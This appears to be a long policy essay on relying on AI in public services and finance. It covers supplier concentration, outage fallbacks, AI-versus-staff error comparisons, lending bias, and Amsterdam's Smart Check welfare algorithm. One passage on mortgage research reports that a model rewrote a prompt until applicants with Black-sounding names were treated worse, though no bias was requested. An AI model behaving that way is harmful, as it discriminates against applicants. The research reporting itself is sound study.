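The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) concludes that AI is linking financial firms more closely through "common technologies and providers". In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this dependence.

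The European Union has gone furthest in supervising the suppliers themselves. Since January 2025 its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave a supplier they depend on. EU authorities can also inspect suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although banks often reach those companies' models through a cloud provider on the list.

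Britain also has rules for critical suppliers, but they bind a company only once the Treasury has designated it. After the AWS outage, Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked the government why AWS had not been designated. The Treasury told Computer Weekly that it was still working with regulators to establish the regime. In July 2026 the Financial Policy Committee was still calling for the regime to be implemented effectively, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

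These rules cover finance and would not help Irena's allowance office. British ministers believe that up to 60 per cent of the government's systems run on clouds, mostly AWS, Microsoft and Google, but PublicTechnology reported that ministers had no detailed figures on the split between the three. The UAE's departments will run their agents through one gateway, so a fault there could affect all of them. A fault in Mira could do the same once it is the only way in.

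### The case for large suppliers

Providers that run everything themselves also fail, often more. Nine large British banks and building societies reported at least 803 hours of outages over roughly two years, according to figures the Treasury Committee published in March 2025. That is about 40 hours a year each, compared with 14.5 hours for the AWS outage. Retail Banker International blamed failures at Barclays and HSBC in early 2025 on old systems that had run out of capacity, and said the industry's preferred fix was moving to the cloud. Large suppliers can also afford security teams that a small insurer or a town council can't.

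Suppose moving banks to the same cloud cut each bank's outages from 40 hours a year to 15. A customer with one account would gain 25 hours of service a year. A customer with accounts at two banks would go from losing access to both at once for about 11 minutes a year, if the banks' outages were independent, to up to 15 hours. The customer with one account is probably more typical.

Some banks shared systems before they moved to the cloud. Flanagan reports in *What to do if your banking app goes down* that Lloyds had 22 outages between April 2025 and March 2026, and Halifax and Bank of Scotland had 20 each. All three belong to the same group, so many of these were probably the same outages counted three times.

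The harm also depends on which service fails. If an AI system that assesses pension applications is down for a day, applicants get their answer a day later, which does less harm than a wrongful refusal that takes months to correct. A day without card payments, prescriptions or an emergency phone line can do serious harm. Assessors should therefore ask first how long people can safely wait, and then how often the service fails. British financial regulators already require banks to set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service and to show that they can stay within it.

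### Listing suppliers and their suppliers

An assessor can start by listing everything the service needs to answer one person. For Irena's allowance office, the list might look like this.

| What the office needs | Its supplier | That supplier's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Customer service software company | Model developer, on cloud A |
| Login | National identity service | Cloud A |
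| Household records | Population register | Government data centre |
| Phones for staff, used if the assistant fails | Call centre software company | Cloud A |

If cloud A stops, the assistant and the phones that were supposed to replace it both stop. The office has no contract with cloud A, so it may not know this unless it asks. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the British technology industry's trade association, calls for suppliers to be more open about such dependencies.

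The assistant works only when the cloud, the model, the login and the register all work. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once 99.6 per cent of the time, and the assistant is down for roughly 35 hours a year. If some of them fail together, total downtime is lower, but more of the office's services stop at once.

### Switching the AI off

A written backup plan shows little until someone tests it. In October 2025 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions said it had plans to support people "through alternative methods" if its digital services failed, but did not say how many people it could serve that way. An office can find out by switching its AI off for an hour on a quiet day, and later for a whole busy day after warning the public.

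Suppose a benefits line gets 10,000 calls a day. The AI deals with 8,000, and 50 staff take 40 calls each. With the AI off, each call takes longer, because staff must collect the facts that the AI used to pass on, so they manage only 30 each:

50 × 30 ÷ 10,000 = 15 per cent of callers served

This may be enough if staff can find the people who can't wait. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 have had a payment stopped. If staff take calls in order, they will reach about 75 of these 500. If a recorded menu sends the 500 to the front, staff can help all of them and still take 1,000 other callers. This works only if the menu doesn't run on the system that has failed.

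Where the fallback is a second AI model, the drill should test its decisions as well as its speed. The office can run 300 old cases through both models. If the results differ in 24, about 8 per cent of applicants could get a different result because they applied during an outage. The office could hold similar cases until the first model is back or give them to staff. OpenAI responded to its 2025 outage by planning regular recovery drills, but those don't test whether a benefits office can manage without OpenAI.

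### Why the fallback shrinks

When a service first adopts AI, the people who used to do the work are still there, so it can go back to them within hours. The service then cuts staff and gives up premises, often because it adopted AI to save that money. Recruiting and training new staff and renting premises would take months, while an outage lasts hours and a provider may give only weeks' notice before retiring a model.

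Services also lose skills as staff leave, even if every leaver is replaced. If 50 staff remain, 15 per cent of them leave each year, and their replacements learn only to work with the AI, about 31 will still know how to handle a case without it after three years, and 22 after five.

Governments also remove offline ways to use their services. During the AWS outage, people who tried to log in to the British tax authority's website to file a return got an error message. Scott (2025) noted in *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* that the government was going ahead with a programme that will leave firms without an offline way to file. A tax return can usually wait a day, but removing the offline option from a service that pays for food or medicine would need much more care.

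Keeping the old workforce idle in case of an outage would be a poor use of public money. Answering the 8,000 calls that the AI takes would require 200 more staff, who might be needed for a few days a year. It would be cheaper to keep a smaller group whose ordinary work keeps them in practice. The staff who redo a random sample of decisions, hear appeals and settle cases like Irena's already work out cases from the documents, so they can serve urgent callers when the AI stops. When an AI fault hit Zendesk's own help line in February 2025, the company used a simpler fallback and sent customers to a web form, but somebody still had to read what they wrote (Zendesk, 2025).

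## Comparing the AI service with the human one

Staffed offices make mistakes too, so a fault in an AI service is a reason against adopting it only if the staff it would replace do better. An assessor needs the same figures for both services, and the provider has to collect those for the staffed service before the staff leave.

### Counting mistakes after the appeals

Suppose 100,000 entitled people apply to an allowance office each year. Staff wrongly refuse 8 per cent of them, and half of those people get the mistake corrected. An AI system wrongly refuses 5 per cent, but only a fifth of those people get it corrected.

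still wrong at the end = error rate × (1 − share corrected)
staff: 8% × (1 − 0.5) = 4%
AI: 5% × (1 − 0.2) = 4%

Either way, 4,000 people never get the money, so the gain in accuracy disappears. Such a difference in correction rates is plausible because an applicant can argue with a clerk on the spot, while a reviewer checking the AI's refusal may open the same record the AI used, as Irena's reviewer did, and find that it supports the refusal.

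The AI service would still have some advantages. About 3,000 fewer people would have to fight for a correction, and if staff take three weeks to decide and the AI takes a day, nearly everyone would get a decision sooner. The office could recover the lost gain by improving its appeals so that half of the AI's mistakes were corrected, leaving 2,500. Without better appeals, it would have to cut the AI's error rate to about 3.1 per cent to get the same result.

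The comparison is fair only if staff and AI decide the same cases. If an office gives the AI the simple claims first, the AI might get 3 per cent of them wrong while staff, left with the hard ones, get 12 per cent wrong. The AI's error rate is then a quarter of the staff's, even if the same staff would get only 2 per cent of the simple claims wrong. An office can avoid this by giving both the same 1,000 recent applications and having auditors redo them, as they did with the allowance office's refusals.

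Both services also need the same measure of success, which should be something applicants care about, such as whether an entitled person had the money 90 days after first trying to apply. A count of wrong decisions would have missed the people in Indiana who gave up before getting a decision. The study of Medicare's WISeR pilot had a similar gap, because it counted treatments but didn't measure patients' health.

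Old files can't show how people will respond to the new service. The office needs a staggered rollout to find that out. With 30 branches, it could switch ten in January, ten in July and ten the following January, in random order, and compare branches that have the AI with those still waiting. A recession would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison much. The last ten branches would have to keep their staff for a year, but the delay would also give appeals from the first branches time to finish.

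Outsiders can rarely compare an AI service with the human one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of its real decisions, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems that public bodies use.

### Loan officers and lending algorithms

Researchers have compared people and algorithms most often in American mortgage lending, where lenders must report applicants' race. According to the NBER summary *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a 2019 working paper by Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers estimated that discrimination by loan officers kept between 0.74 and 1.3 million people from getting a mortgage from 2009 to 2015.

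The algorithms did less well on price. The published version of *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Black and Latino borrowers pay over $450 million a year more in interest than other borrowers of equal risk. The gap was similar at online and other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, but smaller at online lenders for some government-insured loans.

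Newer work suggests that algorithms have less discrimination to remove from approvals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data that included credit scores and debts. Lenders refused about 18 per cent of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white ones, but differences in financial risk explained most of the gap. The unexplained part was about 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in a study of the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that online lenders, whose staff never meet the borrower, had a smaller gap. The improvement since the 1990s may come partly from stricter compliance with the law and partly from automation, since lenders now commonly run applications through software that ignores race.

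An algorithm that ignores race and gender can still misjudge the credit risk of whole groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 personal loans from a platform that approved and priced them without human involvement. If a lender judges risk correctly, it should earn about the same return on each group. This one earned 9.1 per cent a year on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men, so it had overcharged women for their risk. It earned 7.7 per cent on loans to Black borrowers, less than on loans to any other racial group, so it had undercharged them. Letting the model use race and gender would correct both errors, but American fair lending law forbids it.

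Language models can also discriminate in mortgage lending. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested several by asking them to recommend rates for made-up applicants. In three older open models, the racial gap in rates was at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points that an earlier study had found in human decisions, or about $260 a year on a $200,000 loan. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name typical of Black or white Americans, and the models treated both alike. But their internal calculations still contained a signal for race, and decisions flipped when the researchers strengthened it. Another model could also revise the prompt until applicants with Black-sounding names did worse, even though the prompt never asked for bias. A lender should therefore repeat its discrimination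 tests whenever it rewrites the model's instructions.

Bias can also enter before anyone assesses the loan. *MortarBench* (2026) tested AI agents that read applicants' bank statements and found them more likely to class a payment as foreign if the sender had a non-English name, by an average of 58 percentage points for the standard models and 33 for the researchers' own agent. A borrower who receives rent from a tenant with a Hindi name might have to explain payments that another borrower would not.

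### How often officials disagree

Human officials can decide similar cases very differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. Nicole Maestas and colleagues estimated in 2013 that for about 23 per cent of applicants for US disability benefits, the result depended on which examiner they got.

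AI decisions are inconsistent in a different way, as they can depend on how a complaint is worded. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two language models rewrite thousands of real complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles, typical of people of different ages, places, education and social status, without changing the facts. Three AI systems then decided what each person should get. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Differences between groups were at most half a percentage point, so an audit that compared only groups would have found little wrong.

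The systems responded far more strongly to facts than to style. Some of the rewrites may have changed a fact. One outside model flagged material changes in 3 per cent of them and another in 12 per cent, but decisions were still inconsistent across the rewrites that neither model flagged. Converting every complaint to one standard style before the decision removed most of one model's bias by education and status, but left individual decisions as unstable as before.

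An office can measure both kinds of inconsistency by giving 300 files to two clerks separately and to the AI twice, with the applicant's letter reworded the second time. If the clerks disagree on 36 files and the AI gives different decisions on 12, the AI is more consistent. It may still be less accurate, because it could apply a rule wrongly in the same way every time.

Offices can also make their staff more consistent without AI. The Dutch labour inspectorate, the Arbeidsinspectie, studied how municipalities use their discretion over welfare claims. Its advice includes agreeing on what discretion means and having colleagues discuss how they settle applications.

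### Services that nobody has to apply for

Automation may help people most when they don't have to apply at all. The legal scholars Gabriel Scheffler, Ariel Jurow Kleiman and Andrew Hammond report in *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, a guest essay in Moynihan's newsletter, that about 7 million Americans a year are entitled to food stamps but don't get them. With automatic enrolment, the government uses records it already holds to find such people and sign them up. Programmes that come close to this, such as Social Security pensions, reach nearly everyone entitled to them. When Massachusetts suspended automatic enrolment in health insurance, new enrolments fell by 33 per cent.

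Enrolling eligible people who never apply can matter more than deciding applications accurately. Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to an allowance, 75,000 apply, and the office wrongly and permanently refuses 4 per cent of the applicants, or 3,000 people. Enrolling half of the 25,000 who never applied would help 12,500 people, about four times as many as eliminating every wrongful refusal.

The main obstacle is data, because agencies may not know someone's current monthly income and programmes define income differently. Some of the 28 practitioners whom Scheffler and colleagues interviewed also feared that immigration officers would use the shared records. One remedy suggested in the interviews was to share only whether a person qualifies, not the underlying data. Mistakes in automatic enrolment are usually less harmful than mistaken refusals, because a person whom the system overlooks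 can still apply. But if it enrols someone who isn't entitled, the state may later demand the money back.

People who do have to apply can still gain from faster decisions. Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2019 that American online lenders processed mortgage applications 20 per cent faster than other lenders, and did not have more defaults.

### Diagnosis in a simulator

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests to reach a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was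 right in 80 per cent and physicians in 47 per cent.

In Microsoft's first report, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), King and Nori wrote that the system diagnosed up to 85 per cent of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether a test built on rare conditions revealed much about ordinary ones, an objection that the emergency cases answer.

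The study compares diagnostic skill fairly, because both sides worked on the same kinds of case under similar rules. But a simulated patient answers every question and has every test, while a real one may miss a scan because she can't get time off work or her insurer hasn't approved it. If 90 per cent of the physicians' patients completed their tests but only 60 per cent of the AI's did, because nobody phoned to remind them, physicians would correctly diagnose 42 in 100 emergency patients and the AI 48. The AI would lose its lead only if fewer than about 53 per cent of its patients completed their tests. It could therefore stay ahead despite many practical problems, but only a trial with real patients could measure those problems or show whether the patients recover.

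### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took the unusual step of testing its caseworkers for bias as well as its algorithm. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began developing an algorithm called Smart Check to pick the applications instead, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them.

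The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can inspect. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and did not use gender or nationality. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, says that one employee would then check the flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

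Amsterdam had to choose what "fair" meant for its welfare fraud model. It gave the model to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, whose technical audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, applies four definitions of fairness to the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
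| Share whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. These figures imply that city staff had labelled about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones as worth investigating, a difference that may partly reflect their bias. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't treat them equally on all four measures. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly.

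In tests on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

The city corrected the model by giving more weight in its training data to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not. The gap by nationality nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

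Smart Check had opponents throughout. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop the project. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables the council had objected to, including age, but continued.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The audit suggests that the city had set the flagging threshold too low, which would be easy to fix, but the audit gives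 no similarly simple explanation for the new bias.

Chance could account for some of the gap between women and men. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants, a 22 per cent difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the pilot was probably too small to show whether the model discriminated by gender.

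The city's own research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center article says caseworkers judged the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had completely replaced them, leaving the city nothing to compare its first real results with.

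In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Applications went back to caseworkers whom the city knew to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

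Stopping was reasonable, since the model had not clearly done better than the staff. By the same standard, the city should also have changed how its caseworkers chose applications to investigate. It could have learned more by sending every application to both the model and a caseworker for a year, and investigating a random sample of those that neither flagged.

### Improve it, forbid it, or change the policy

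Some of the people involved wanted to continue with better safeguards. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why cities hold AI to a higher standard than staff, and expects any solution to take trial and error. Lending is the best precedent for this view. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in American fair lending and found that lenders follow minimum anti-discrimination practices that are largely absent in other fields. They credit supervision of lenders, which recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost always leave out. Hedden and Raghavan's argument that discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in many also supports this view. However, Amsterdam tested its model for years and still could not tell whether it discriminated.

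Others want humans to keep making such decisions. Amnesty International (2023) argues that it is practically impossible to develop systems free of bias or discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, also doubts that a government may legitimately use past data to judge how its citizens will behave. A fair and accurate system would answer Amnesty's objection but not de Zwart's. But de Zwart's objection also applies to caseworkers, who judge people by patterns they remember from past cases. His supporters could reply that applicants can question a caseworker, and the city can hold the caseworker responsible.

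A third group blames the policy. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place, and that only tackling its deeper causes can prevent discrimination. Members of the Participation Council wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the constant demands for documents. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

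Policies change slowly, and people need a decision this month, so this view does little to help an assessor choose between two services. But it is useful to ask, as this view suggests, whether a perfectly accurate version would still do harm. A system that reclaimed a year's childcare benefit over a missing €100 would have ruined parents even if it had made no errors.

### When a person should decide

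An office with few caseworkers can use a rough formula to decide which cases they should take:

value of a person deciding = errors avoided per case × loss per month × months until corrected

The first term is the AI's error rate minus the person's. Suppose half an hour of a caseworker's time costs €30.

| Decision | Errors avoided per 100 cases | Loss per month | Months until corrected | Value of a person deciding |
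|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on a kettle | 2 | €40 | 1 | €0.80 |
| Overdraft, when another bank will lend | 2 | €150 | 0.5 | €1.50 |
| Overdraft, when no other bank will lend | 2 | €150 | 12 | €36 |
| Rent allowance, documents match the records | 1 | €300 | 5 | €15 |
| Rent allowance, documents contradict the records | 15 | €300 | 5 | €225 |

More severe errors cause a greater loss per month. Errors last longer when they are hard to reverse or leave the affected person with no alternative, which is why only one of the overdrafts justifies the cost. Unusual cases matter because a human worker can avoid more errors in them, by phoning an employer or reading a lease that the system never received.

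Adding a person can also make decisions worse, as it did with most of the judges who overrode a bail algorithm. A person therefore helps mainly where they can find out something the system doesn't know.

The formula fails for irreversible losses, such as a deportation or a cancer that grew while treatment was on hold. In these cases, it is safer to let the AI approve requests but require a qualified person to examine the case before any refusal takes effect. People who oppose automating these decisions on principle will reject the formula altogether, because it would automate them as soon as the AI made fewer mistakes than people.

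The office must also find the unusual cases, and it can't count on the AI to spot them all. Irena's application looked ordinary because the form and the register agreed, so she would have reached a clerk only if she had been able to ask for one.
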